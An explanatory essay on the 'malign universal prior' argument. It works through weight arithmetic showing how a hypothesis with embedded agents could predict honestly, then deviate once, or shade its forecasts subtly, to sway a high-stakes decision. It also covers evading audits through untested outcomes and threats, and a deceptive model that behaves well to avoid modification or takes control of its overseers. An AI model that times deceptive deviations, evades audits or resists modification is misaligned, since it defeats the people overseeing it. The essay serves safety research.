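# How a malign hypothesis could predict honestly and deviate once, at a high-stakes prediction

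## How a weighted mixture of hypotheses predicts

Bayesian prediction forecasts the next item in a stream of data by combining the predictions of many hypotheses, each weighted by its simplicity and its record so far. Its most general form, Solomonoff induction, dates from the 1960s, and theorists use it as a model of ideal learning. In a 2016 blog post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this ideal is flawed because some of the hypotheses may contain intelligent agents, which could have their own reasons to influence the forecasts. Such a hypothesis might predict correctly until it has gained enough weight, then give one false prediction where an important decision depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether this would work, and much of the disagreement is about simple arithmetic with the weights.

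### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis here is a program that takes in all the observations so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one. It can be as simple as a program that always gives a probability of 0.7 that the next bit is a 1, whatever came before, or as complex as a full simulation of the Earth with a pointer to the one thermometer whose readings make up the data.

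A mixture is a predictor that gives every hypothesis a weight and then averages. In the notation of Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, slightly simplified, the mixture's probability for a next observation x is

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

where p₁(x) is the probability that the first hypothesis assigns to x, and w₁ is that hypothesis's current share of the total weight. After each observation the weights change, and the new weights go into the next average.

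Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the usual choice is 2⁻ᴸ for a program L bits long. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* motivates this choice by imagining a general-purpose computer fed a random string of coin flips. The probability that the string starts with a particular L-bit program is 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so long programs start with very little weight, though never zero. A program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight.

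Once data arrive, Bayes's rule turns prior weights into posterior weights. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the total is 1. For two hypotheses A and B the rescaling cancels out, which makes it easier to work with odds:

new odds of A to B = old odds × (A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

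Take three hypotheses about a stream of bits. Coin always gives 0 and 1 equal chances. Ones predicts a 1 every time, with certainty. Switch predicts twenty 1s, then only 0s. Suppose the programs for Coin, Ones and Switch are 8, 10 and 13 bits long, so their prior weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1.

The first bit is a 1. Coin gave it probability 1/2 and the other two gave it probability 1, so the ratio becomes 16 : 8 : 1. After five 1s it is 1 : 8 : 1. After twenty, Coin's part has shrunk to about 1/33,000, but Ones still outweighs Switch by 8 to 1, as it did before the first bit. Two hypotheses keep the same odds relative to each other for as long as they make the same predictions.

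Ones and Switch first disagree on the twenty-first bit, where Ones predicts a 1 and Switch predicts a 0. The mixture gives a 1 a probability of about 8/9, the share of the weight held by hypotheses that predict it. If the bit is a 1, Switch's weight falls to zero and stays there, because later updates can only multiply it. A hypothesis that gives some probability to both bits loses less weight when it is wrong. If Ones had given the 1 a probability of 0.8 and Switch had given it 0.4, the odds of Ones against Switch would only have doubled, from 8:1 to 16:1.

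A factor of two in weight is one bit. Measuring weight in bits puts program length and predictive success on the same scale, so a hypothesis that starts ten bits behind its rival has to out-predict it by ten bits to reach equal weight.

### The mixture over all programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing over all programs, and Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous a few years later. The resulting weights are called the universal prior. This prior is appealing because if any program generates the data, that program has positive weight in the mixture, and the mixture's predictions will eventually approach the right ones. Bounds on total error limit how much error the mixture can make along the way.

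The universal prior weights programs by their length, regardless of running time. A short program is not penalized even if it runs for a trillion trillion steps before each prediction. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that this doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by simplicity, because the prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data instead. Running time is central to the question of malign hypotheses because simulating a whole universe takes very little code but an enormous amount of time.

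No computer can run the full mixture. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program computes the predictor's forecast and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A universal predictor must learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

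The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Sterkenburg points out that, for any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the prior assign to it can be anything. This is a reason for some caution about any argument that depends on ten or twenty bits.

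Solomonoff called this mixture a "gold standard" for induction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a version of it as the formal optimum for inference in the limit of infinite compute, and see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate" means much here, because any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal if the language is suitably chosen, and no computable method has the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The idealization has a more modest use in studying malign hypotheses. It removes limits on computing time and the incidental details of a particular design, so we can focus on which programs have most of the weight when the important prediction comes.

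### How agents could get into a short program

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates Christiano's idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one fixed rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a starting pattern rich enough to lead to intelligent life, and an instruction to read off one cell at regular intervals might together fit into 16 bytes, and puts the plausible range for such a universe at 10 to 1,000 bytes. If this universe runs long enough, agents with preferences may evolve and spread across the grid. They may discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that the program computing their world is short and so has noticeable weight in the universal prior. If they can also guess which cells the simplest programs would read off, they can use those cells to output any stream they like. They could simulate other universes, look for places where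 somebody relies on the universal prior for a big decision, and output accurate predictions of the data there. Influencing such a decision is a way to gain resources in a universe they cannot otherwise reach. Xu's example, admittedly contrived, is a decision about which program to write and run next, where the agents would like the answer to be a program that shares their values.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* challenges this story on the grounds that the universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can neither run it nor simulate anyone who does. They can study a computable stand-in, but one that people find practical would probably favor fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow. A commenter replied that the agents can influence a predictor without replicating it, just as one of ten experts advising a government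 can guess which signals the government trusts without building a second government to test them on. That seems right, though it leaves open how good the agents' guesses would be. The puzzle about a single false prediction arises for any hypothesis whose predictions come from an agent that wants to influence whoever relies on them, not just for the Game of Life.

### Two hypotheses and one decision

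Let M (for malign) be one such hypothesis, and let H be an honest hypothesis, which always gives its best prediction of the data. Both predict a stream of 2²⁰ observations, a little over a million. Almost all of these are routine, and on the routine ones H and M give identical probabilities. One prediction somewhere in the stream, called the critical prediction, will decide something important. M may deviate there, which means giving a deliberately false probability.

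If M's program is ten bits longer than H's, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of H. They stay there until the critical prediction, whether it comes after a hundred observations or a million, because H and M make the same predictions until then. A third hypothesis that predicts worse than H and M by only a thousandth of a bit per observation will be more than a thousand bits behind by the end of the stream. Late in the stream, the mixture may therefore consist of little besides H, M and others that predict just as well.

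Now suppose the important decision is whether to run an unfamiliar program. A slow audit will eventually find the program harmless or harmful, and that verdict is the next observation in the stream. The engineers have to decide before the audit finishes, so they use the mixture to compute the probability that the verdict will be "harmless".

The mixture outputs a probability, and how the engineers should act on it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the general rule for choosing between two actions, which is to take one if the probability is above a threshold and the other if it is below, with the losses determining the threshold. Suppose that running a harmful program would be 99 times as bad as leaving a harmless one unused. If p is the probability of "harmless", running the program has an expected loss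 of 99 × (1 − p), and leaving it unused has an expected loss of p. These are equal at p = 0.99, so engineers who want to minimize their expected loss will run the program only if the mixture gives "harmless" a probability of at least 99%.

The weight M needs to change what the engineers do depends on whether its agent wants to stop them from running the program or get them to run it. In the first case, the program is harmless, H gives "harmless" a probability of 99.9%, and M gives it 0.1%. In the second, the program is harmful, H gives "harmless" only 5%, and M gives it 99.9%.

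| M's program compared with H's | M's share of the weight | Harmless program: mixture's probability of "harmless", and decision | Harmful program: mixture's probability of "harmless", and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 99.8%, run | 5.1%, leave |
| 6 bits longer | 1.5% | 98.4%, leave | 6.5%, leave |
| same length | 50% | 50%, leave | 52%, leave |
| 6 bits shorter | 98.5% | 1.6%, leave | 98.4%, leave |
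| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 0.2%, leave | 99.8%, run |

M can block the harmless program with slightly less than 1% of the weight, but it needs slightly more than 99% to get the harmful one run. M's forecasts are about equally false in the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the engineers' threshold. The mixture can therefore cause a wrong decision even when its forecast is nearly right, as when it gives a 98.4% probability that a program is harmless and H alone would have given 99.9%. A much larger error, such as giving a harmful program a 52% probability of being harmless, can do no damage because the program still isn't run.

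Bayes's rule does not account for an error's effect on the world, which depends on what somebody was about to do. When the audit comes back "harmless", the rule multiplies H's weight by 0.999 and M's by 0.001, so M loses about ten bits relative to H. M would lose the same ten bits for a false prediction about tomorrow's drizzle with the same probabilities, because the loss depends only on those probabilities.

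The engineers could also compare the forecasts of H and M instead of acting on the average. They would see that the two differ for the first time in a million observations, and they could wait for the audit.

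## The case that one well-timed false prediction is enough

M loses its ten bits when the audit comes back, after the engineers have either run the program or left it unused. Christiano's argument depends on that delay. If the agents behind M have gained enough weight beforehand, they can give up some of it to change one decision.

### Gaining weight and waiting

To gain that weight, the agents have to predict about as well as honest hypotheses do. Christiano expects them to manage this because they can choose where to compete. They gain nothing from predicting a stream that nobody will act on, so they consider only streams that someone feeds to this predictor to make an important decision. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update. Suppose the agents work out how common each such stream is and predict accordingly. If a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it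 gave to what happened, no other way of predicting scores better on average across those streams. The agents' weight relative to any rival should therefore, on average, hold steady or grow as the data come in.

That average covers many places, and a specialized hypothesis can do better in any particular one. A hypothesis that points to one camera on Earth predicts that camera's footage from the first frame, while the agents have to spread their early predictions over every camera they might be imitating. But the specialized hypothesis needs program length to specify the camera, and researchers disagree about the bit counts that determine whether it does better overall than the agents.

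In 2021 Christiano retold the scheme from the agents' side and added detail on how they choose targets. The agents' physics fits into a tiny Turing machine (a simple abstract computer), perhaps with 22 states, and they know that some other civilizations, perhaps one in a million, define their universal prior with Turing machines. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to influencing those civilizations. Their scientists can't be sure how a program would read data out of their universe, so they send a stream through many channels at once. They favor streams from civilizations whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe a high weight and whose decisions are most worth corrupting.

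These scientists never learn whether their attempt worked. They have studied the other civilization closely enough to know its data up to the decision, so they write out those data accurately and then write something false. A program that reads this stream eventually makes a bad prediction and loses its weight, but Christiano argues that this need not happen before the critical prediction.

Xu adds in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the program needs no explicit instruction to switch from true to false predictions. The agents decide to switch by reasoning about their situation, so in Xu's view the switch adds nothing to the program's length, though defenders of honest hypotheses dispute this.

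Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider programs that are supposed to output only 1s, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length output 1s for a very long time and then a 0. To be completely sure of a random program of that length without reading its code, an observer has to watch for as long as the longest such delay. That delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so no computable formula can turn a program's length into a trial period that is always long enough. Allowing only fast programs doesn't solve this, because a slightly longer program can delay the 0 further. This is a worst case, and a long run of 1s is still some evidence that a program is safe.

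M can wait without losing weight relative to H only while its predictions match H's exactly. In the version of the argument that Cole Wyeth (2025) discusses in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the agents run many simulations of the predictor's world and intervene in different ones right after different important decisions. Together, the simulations give some probability to a break in ordinary physics after every important decision. If that probability is 1% and no break comes, M loses about a seventieth of a bit relative to H, which adds up to about a bit and a half over a hundred such decisions.

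Wyeth expects a predictor to learn eventually that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though perhaps only after many years. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, argues that the simulators can keep starting new simulations from the real, undisturbed history, so the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall. That can't go on forever, since the weights of all the simulations must add up to a finite total, but it could go on long enough to matter.

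### What the false prediction costs

Suppose M has 0.9 of the weight at the critical prediction and H has the other 0.1. M gives the true outcome a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and H gives it a probability close to 1. The mixture's probability for the true outcome is then 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, so anyone who acts on the outcome with the higher probability will act on the false one.

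Later the true outcome comes in, and Bayes's rule changes M's share to

0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ ÷ (0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.009

M's share of the mixture has fallen from nine tenths to less than a hundredth. The rule has worked correctly and will protect later decisions from M, but it could not protect this one.

M can't recover by going back to accurate predictions, because the odds between M and H stay fixed while the two predict alike. H remains about 114 times as heavy as M. To regain its earlier odds, M would have to out-predict H by ten bits, but H's predictions are already as good as the data allow. If H's probabilities are correct, the chance that M's odds against H ever rise by a factor of 1,024 is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever the agents try, including gambling on unlikely outcomes.

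A second deviation would therefore start from a share of about 0.87%, just short of the 0.9% M would need to make the engineers reject a harmless program. Rejection is also the easier outcome to cause. A blatant false prediction works only once, so agents who want the most from it will save it for the decision they care about most. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deviation as an "error" which can be "carefully placed to do the most damage".

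The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment on a 2017 post by Jessica Taylor that a malign hypothesis can't differ from the correct one all the time, because it loses weight whenever somebody observes the true answer to a question it got wrong. She therefore expects attackers to design hypotheses that start to differ only late, so that a long period of passive observation won't expose them.

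When a false prediction reduces their hypothesis's weight, the agents lose only their influence over this predictor's later predictions, which may matter little to them once the important decision is over. In Christiano's picture, nobody can run the full universal prior, so the relevant people are reasoning about what it would predict, and the agents' universe doesn't stop when a prediction fails. If the agents instead thought that they existed only because somebody was running their program, and that the run would end at the first error, a false prediction would look like suicide to them.

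One difficulty with this answer is that if people only reason about the agents, the agents' choice affects the prediction only to the extent that this reasoning tracks what the agents would really do. Christiano concedes that the whole argument fails if no agents regard that connection as a reason to act, and he expects many people to disagree with the argument at this point. One possible repair is for the people using the predictor to simulate the early history of such civilizations and check whether they commit to the scheme. A commitment would then influence the prediction causally.

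### A year's thought, a year early

Taylor's post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a prediction that a malign hypothesis would have reason to wait for. Some people build an inductor, a predictor of the kind discussed here, and feed it bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. The inductor won't receive those bits until the year is over, but the people outside can ask it to predict them now and read the person's predicted conclusions a year early.

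Taylor presents this as a demonstration and doubts that it is the best way to use an inductor, but it fits Christiano's argument well. People will act on the prediction and learn only a year later whether it was true. The agents could supply a manipulative message instead of the person's conclusions, one that lets them take over the system of whoever relies on it.

The agents can limit how much weight M loses on a long false message by hedging. Without hedging, M would give the person's real report almost no probability and lose nearly all its weight. Suppose instead that M puts half of its probability on one manipulative message and spreads the other half over possible reports exactly as H does. M then gives whatever the person really writes at least half the probability that H gave it, so M loses at most one bit relative to H. If M started with 0.9 of the weight, it still has 0.82 after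 the real report comes in.

In the meantime, the agents' manipulative message has a probability of about 45% in the mixture. H spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible reports, so each one is very unlikely. If the people outside ask for the most probable report, they get the agents' message. If they draw a report at random from the mixture, they get it almost half the time, and M could try this again next year.

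### Shaded predictions

A yes-or-no forecast leaves less room to hide a message, but the agents may need to change the forecast only slightly. Wyeth suggests that agents could subtly shift probabilities at pivotal moments, and we can use the engineers' rule to work out how subtle those shifts could be.

Take the harmless program again, to which H gives a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and let M have 0.9 of the weight. Instead of the 0.1% that would cost it ten bits, M can give "harmless" 98.8%. The mixture then comes to 98.9%, just under the engineers' threshold of 99%. They leave the program unused, and when the audit finds it harmless M loses

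log₂(0.999 ÷ 0.988) ≈ 0.016 bits

relative to H. In the rare case that the program turns out to be harmful after all, M gains 3.6 bits, because it gave that outcome twelve times the probability that H did. If H's 99.9% is right, M's average loss is about 0.012 bits per program, so it could block around 80 harmless programs before losing a single bit. M's budget is measured in bits, and the rule of one deviation holds only for large ones.

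Shading works well for blocking harmless programs because the honest forecast is already close to the engineers' threshold. Getting a harmful program run is much harder. Suppose H gives "harmless" 5%, and M outweighs H by 1,024 to 1. M must then give "harmless" about 99.1% to bring the mixture above 99%. When the audit finds the program harmful, M loses about 6.7 bits relative to H and keeps about 91% of the weight. That is still enough to block harmless programs, but not to get a second harmful one run.

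The shading would be hard to detect from the forecasts alone. A forecaster who gives 98.8% to things that happen 99.9% of the time is slightly too cautious, and many honest forecasters are worse calibrated. Unlike an ordinary careless forecaster, the agents can be slightly too cautious only about the programs they want to stop.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

M loses weight only if the true outcome enters the data, and sometimes the decision itself prevents that. David Matolcsi's 2024 post *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes such a decision. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization and asks a superintelligent oracle how likely our president is to approve, ten years from now, of how we handled the crisis if we go to war, and how likely if we give in to the aliens' demands.

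In Matolcsi's story, the oracle honestly tries to predict what it will observe. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers want the aliens to win and will make the president approve of giving in and disapprove of war. It predicts those reactions, so humanity gives in, and nobody finds out how the president would have felt about a war.

Suppose H assigns a 90% chance of approval after a war and 30% after giving in. M also assigns 30% after giving in, but only 10% after a war. With 0.9 of the weight on M, the mixture assigns an 18% chance of approval after a war, so giving in looks better. If the president gives in, then approves or disapproves ten years later, M and H will have assigned that outcome the same probability, so their relative weights don't change. M can then do the same in the next crisis.

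The agents can support either side this way, because they only have to make the option they oppose look worse than it is, without exaggerating the merits of the one they want. If people then reject the opposed option, the false prediction is never tested. Even if M gave war no chance of approval, it would need more than two thirds of the weight to stop the mixture from favoring war. The agents also need people to follow the forecast. If humanity went to war anyway and the president approved, M would lose about 3.2 bits in the version with the 10% forecast.

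Threats are protected in the same way. According to a reply in the comments on Wyeth's post, a hypothesis that promises rewards for obedience loses weight when the rewards fail to appear, but one that threatens punishment for disobedience may never be tested, because everybody obeys. The engineers could create this problem by cancelling the audit of every program they decide not to run, to save money. M could then give a harmless program a 0.1% chance of being harmless and never lose the ten bits.

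A successful deviation can also remove whatever would have punished it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses a trained model that has a goal of its own and behaves well so that training won't modify it. The paper argues that if the model can carry out a deviation, it also has a way to remove the threat of modification, though it must know of that way to plan on it. Something similar could happen with M if the agents want the engineers to run a program that shares their values. That program might take control of the predictor before the audit finishes, leaving no one to update the weights. If it failed, M would lose weight in the usual way, so agents relying on this route have to account for the chance of failure.

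### Acting on a coin flip

Controlling a stream of data takes resources that the agents could use for something else, and most of them may think it isn't worth doing. Christiano responds that they can take part with a low probability. A program in the mixture can use random bits. If a civilization joins the scheme only when a coin lands heads, it halves both the resources it expects to use and the weight behind the false prediction.

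This improves the bargain when the malign hypotheses' share of the mixture is already close to 1, because the benefit depends on that share, which then barely changes. Suppose they outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1, which gives them 99.9% of the weight. After the coin flip the ratio is 500 to 1, and they still have 99.8%.

If the agents start with a 1,000 to 1 advantage over the honest hypotheses, a one-in-ten chance that they act reduces the odds to 100 to 1 and their share to 99%. A one-in-a-hundred chance, which Christiano counts as a loss of about seven bits, reduces the odds to 10 to 1 and their share to 91%. The odds become even at one chance in a thousand. So, given that initial advantage, believing that only 1% of such civilizations would bother to act is not enough to refute the argument.

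All of this depends on the malign hypotheses having that advantage in weight. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 against them, a coin flip cuts their share from 0.1% to 0.05%, and their influence falls about as fast as the resources they use. Christiano also notes that randomizing may no longer sacrifice only a little influence when other agents are trying to control the same prediction, since a group that halves its weight loses influence to its competitors.

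Xu uses randomization to answer a different worry about competition, that agents with opposing goals would cancel each other out and so wouldn't try. If agents in 100 equally weighted universes want different things from the same decision, those in each universe can act with a 1% chance and expect roughly a hundredth of the resources at stake. That is a little optimistic if they act independently, because the chance that agents from exactly one universe act is about 37%. The rest of the time, nobody acts or several get in each other's way. They would do better with an agreement, and Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that civilizations in this position would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources on the contest.

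## The case that honest hypotheses outweigh those that plan to deviate

The agents lose little by randomizing only if malign hypotheses already outweigh honest ones. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued that they don't. Cohen accepts that short programs can contain intelligent agents, but he doubts that such agents could target a false prediction or would want to, and he expects an honest program to forecast equally well in fewer bits. Christiano replied in the comments, and after a long exchange they agreed that they disagreed mostly about the lengths of unwritten programs.

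### Switching without an instruction to switch

A program that predicts correctly for a while and then deviates seems to need everything an honest program needs, plus an instruction to switch. It would then always be longer than its honest counterpart and have less weight. For example, Switch, the program that predicts twenty 1s and then only 0s, is three bits longer than Ones, and the extra bits specify the switch.

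Mark Xu answers in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a program containing agents needs no such instruction, because the agents decide to switch. Some arithmetic programs also change their behavior without being instructed to. Consider a program that outputs a 1 if n² + n + 41 is prime and a 0 if it isn't, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It outputs forty 1s in a row. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the program outputs its first 0. Xu is therefore right that a program's behavior can change late without adding to the program's length. But this program is still longer than Ones, which needs no arithmetic, so someone who has seen forty 1s should still bet on Ones. Similarly, even if M's switch adds no length, M still has to be shorter than the honest programs that predict the same data equally well.

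Xu also gives an example in which a roundabout program is the shortest one. His imagined language, python^10, is ordinary Python except that programmers must type every letter or digit outside quotation marks ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can type those four letters ten times each and put a normal Python program inside the quotation marks. That takes 66 characters, and the saving grows with every further letter of code. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 would therefore use exec and bypass any safety feature that python^10 has and Python lacks.

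A simulated universe could be a detour of this kind. To predict what someone types next, a program could simulate the person, the Earth, our whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Our universe may be simpler to describe than the Earth because it had a simpler beginning, but the program then has to find one person's typing in it. If the other universe is simpler still, simulating it might save bits. A detour through agents is more dangerous than one through python^10, where exec does exactly what the programmer wrote, but it matters only if honest programs can't save the same bits.

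### The honest forecast inside M

Cohen thinks honest hypotheses can outweigh those that plan to deviate. To deviate well, a malign hypothesis M has to compute the true prediction and then determine when and how to depart from it. The part that computes the true prediction could serve as a hypothesis on its own, and Cohen argues that this part must be simpler than the whole.

Christiano replies that a part of a computation can be longer than the program that produces it. Suppose a 200-bit program tries every 1,000-bit program in turn until one fits the data so far, and then predicts with it. Writing out the program it finds as a separate hypothesis would take 1,000 bits, so that hypothesis would start 800 bits behind the 200-bit program.

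This alone doesn't rescue M. Suppose we add 20 bits to the search program that make it falsify one prediction. Deleting those bits leaves an honest program with about a million times the weight of the dishonest one. Cohen's argument works here because the deviation is a separate piece of code.

If the malign hypothesis M simulates a universe full of agents, it has no separate piece of code for deviating that could be deleted to make it honest. The agents know the truth, so their universe contains a record of their honest forecast. An honest program could run the same universe and read that record, but it would have to find it first. The agents chose their broadcasting channel because short programs are likely to read it, and they have no reason to keep their private records anywhere as easy to read. In Xu's guess of 16 bytes for a Game of Life universe, about 2 bytes go to the instruction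 for reading out a cell. If finding the record took 6 bytes instead of 2, the honest program would be 32 bits longer than M, and M would outweigh it by about four billion to one.

An honest program could also do the agents' reasoning without the agents. Christiano regards this as the crucial step, and notes that if it always worked, nobody would need any other protection against malign hypotheses, because the simplest hypothesis would be honest. Cohen agrees and says this is his main view. In case he is wrong, he works on other protections, such as a predictor that asks for the true answer when its hypotheses disagree. Christiano thinks Cohen is clearly wrong about predictors with unlimited computing power and probably wrong about smaller ones, though Christiano would like someone to study the smaller ones more seriously.

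A small difference in length would be enough to determine which hypothesis has more weight. If good hypotheses are a trillion bits long, Christiano says, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest one to need 100 bits more. That is one part in ten billion of its length, but it would reduce its relative weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Cohen had pictured the difference as random noise, which could favor either hypothesis.

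### Making the anthropic update without agents

An honest program would have to copy the reasoning of the anthropic update. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the agents, so they need to care only about those, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents gain 30 to 40 bits over a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly.

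Cohen proposes programming the update directly. The program would take the universal prior, restrict it to data streams that somebody uses for important decisions, and predict accordingly. It would gain the same bits as the malign hypothesis without containing anyone who might deviate later.

Christiano objects that such a program has to describe the universal prior inside itself. Writing an interpreter for a language in that same language usually takes more code than writing down a simple universe. Cohen replies that the agents have this overhead too, since they also have to represent the prior, using physics that nobody designed for the purpose. He thinks universes that organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as universes that produce life. Earth, the only example we have, does not support his view, because general-purpose computers appeared here only after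 intelligent agents wanted them.

Christiano argues that the honest program has to define "a data stream whose predictions somebody would want to influence", while the malign one needs only a readout rule that agents could have guessed, such as "read the highest-energy events" or "read the sequence that appears most often". He considers it extremely likely that the malign program's rule is shorter. Cohen thinks the two are closer in length, because a rule for finding the agents' signals also has to choose between competing signals and turn physical marks into bits. His rough estimates favor the honest program by tens of bits.

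Cole Wyeth made a similar comparison in 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He had thought that the universal prior was the correct way to reason, so if it gave serious weight to simulators, we should too. Conversations at a conference partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor. They could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis therefore needs bits to point to the predictor. The agents' hypothesis doesn't need extra bits for most of that information, because the agents only care about decision makers.

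But M must also specify the agents' physics, and Wyeth argues that this limits its advantage. Intelligent life fills the agents' universe, so given their physics, "intelligent life" takes few extra bits to define. An honest hypothesis could include the same physics purely as a definition and use it to find the predictor. It would then be only slightly longer than M. How much longer is unclear, since the program must still contain instructions for applying a definition from one universe to another, and an extra 20 bits would make its prior probability about a million times smaller than M's.

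According to Wyeth, the agents' universe must also be simple, produce life fairly early, and have plenty of spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit. He calls the argument "not obviously logically flawed" in substance but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. His post is the newest in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong list that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026.

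Another approach changes what a hypothesis has to describe. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy traces the malign hypotheses' advantage to "bridge rules", which connect a hypothesis's universe to one predictor's observations. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses about the world as a whole and needs no bridge rules. Malign hypotheses still exist in it, but Kosoy argues that they lose their astronomical advantage. Christiano agrees that this removes one advantage but doubts that it is enough, because simple safeguards such as confidence thresholds work only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones.

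### Sending a signal without seeing the output

Cohen also has an objection that doesn't depend on finding a shorter honest program. In the version of Solomonoff induction he uses, each program is a Turing machine with work tapes, where it does its calculations, and an output tape that it can write on but never read. The agents exist only in the calculations on the work tapes. Nothing they observe depends on the output, so they can't find out by experiment what their universe is writing.

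In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states that reads three binary tapes can be in 80 situations. In each one it can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. All of them are equally likely and compatible with the same physics and the same agents. Agents who pick one at random and act on it lose about 127 bits, however intelligent they are.

If Cohen lived in such a universe and wanted to influence whoever was watching, the best plan he can think of would be to live so that they conclude that virtue is rewarded, vice isn't, and nuclear waste is easy to store. He wouldn't expect to be able to do this from a very simple region of the universe. A much simpler machine could probably have produced that region's output, so a universe with a lot of weight is more likely to output its complicated and interesting parts, which its inhabitants would least like to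 disturb.

Christiano agrees that the agents can't know the output rule. He denies that they need to, because the programs that read some other part of their universe drop out of the mixture. The agents' advantage depends on how the share of output rules that read a channel they use compares with the share that read the intended camera, which is also very small. For illustration, Christiano supposes that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all rules read one particular camera on Earth and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a sufficiently advanced civilization could control. Almost all rules would then miss the agents' channel, but the agents would still have a 400-bit advantage over the camera.

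They can also use many channels at once. Christiano suggests arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras. This helps less than one might expect from the number of channels. A reply under Wyeth's post makes a similar point about simulations, that running a trillion of them doesn't multiply a civilization's weight by a trillion. Picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, so if the copies are otherwise alike, together they have about as much weight as a single copy that needs no such label. Extra copies help to the extent that they occupy places a short rule would read anyway.

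The agents don't know whether a signal will come out as a 0 or a 1, but this does little harm. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the agents want the predictor to output a 1 next. They send 01101. A program that reads the signal correctly matches the first four bits and then predicts a 1. A program that flips every bit outputs 10010, so it gets the first bit wrong and loses its weight before it can predict a 0.

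Cohen accepts that the agents have some control, since writing a string somewhere in their universe makes it slightly more likely to appear in the output, but he thinks this control is extremely imprecise. Both sides agree that a specific false prediction requires a long and accurate signal. Christiano expects a civilization with billions of years to manage this on some channel, and the camera's designers, after all, never tried to make their footage easy for a Turing machine to find.

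Timing is another difficulty, because a rule that reads one cell from the first moment will output a lot of nonsense before any agents evolve, and will have lost its weight by the time they can control it. Xu answers that a rule can start late, and that "start at step 10¹⁰⁰" is hardly longer than "start at step 0". A hypothesis about a camera must also skip billions of years of history. But only some large numbers have short descriptions. An arbitrary 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to write down, and Wyeth, crediting Demski, notes that specifying a very late time may take too many bits. The agents would need to broadcast at times with short descriptions, and still exist when those times come.

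If a rule reads the cell at every tick, the agents may also be too slow to calculate each answer as they go. They could calculate the whole stream beforehand and broadcast it later. If their physics doesn't let them change a cell that quickly, they would look for a slower channel.

### Agents who think a mistake would end their world

Even agents who could aim a false prediction might not want to. If they think the first error would end their world, Cohen expects far more support among them for keeping it going than for ending it at exactly the right moment, on the small chance of improving someone else's. They also wouldn't need to do anything to predict well if their universe's output has matched the data so far, since they could let the laws of physics carry on.

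Christiano doubts that agents would find themselves in this position, because a universe is very unlikely to match a camera's footage by accident. He has in mind a channel that hasn't started yet, like a camera that nobody has built. He also answers that people only reason about the agents and never run them, which raises again the decision-theoretic problem he concedes.

Suppose Cohen is right about most civilizations. The ones that send accurate predictions and never deviate are honest hypotheses in practice, and their programs are about as short as M's. If one civilization in 32 deviates, which is roughly Cohen's guess, and all of them predict equally well until then, the deviators have about 3% of the weight. That is enough to make the engineers reject a harmless program, for which M needs just under 1%, but far below the 99% M needs to get a harmful program run. The fear of being switched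 off would therefore protect the engineers only from the second mistake, which is the more dangerous one.

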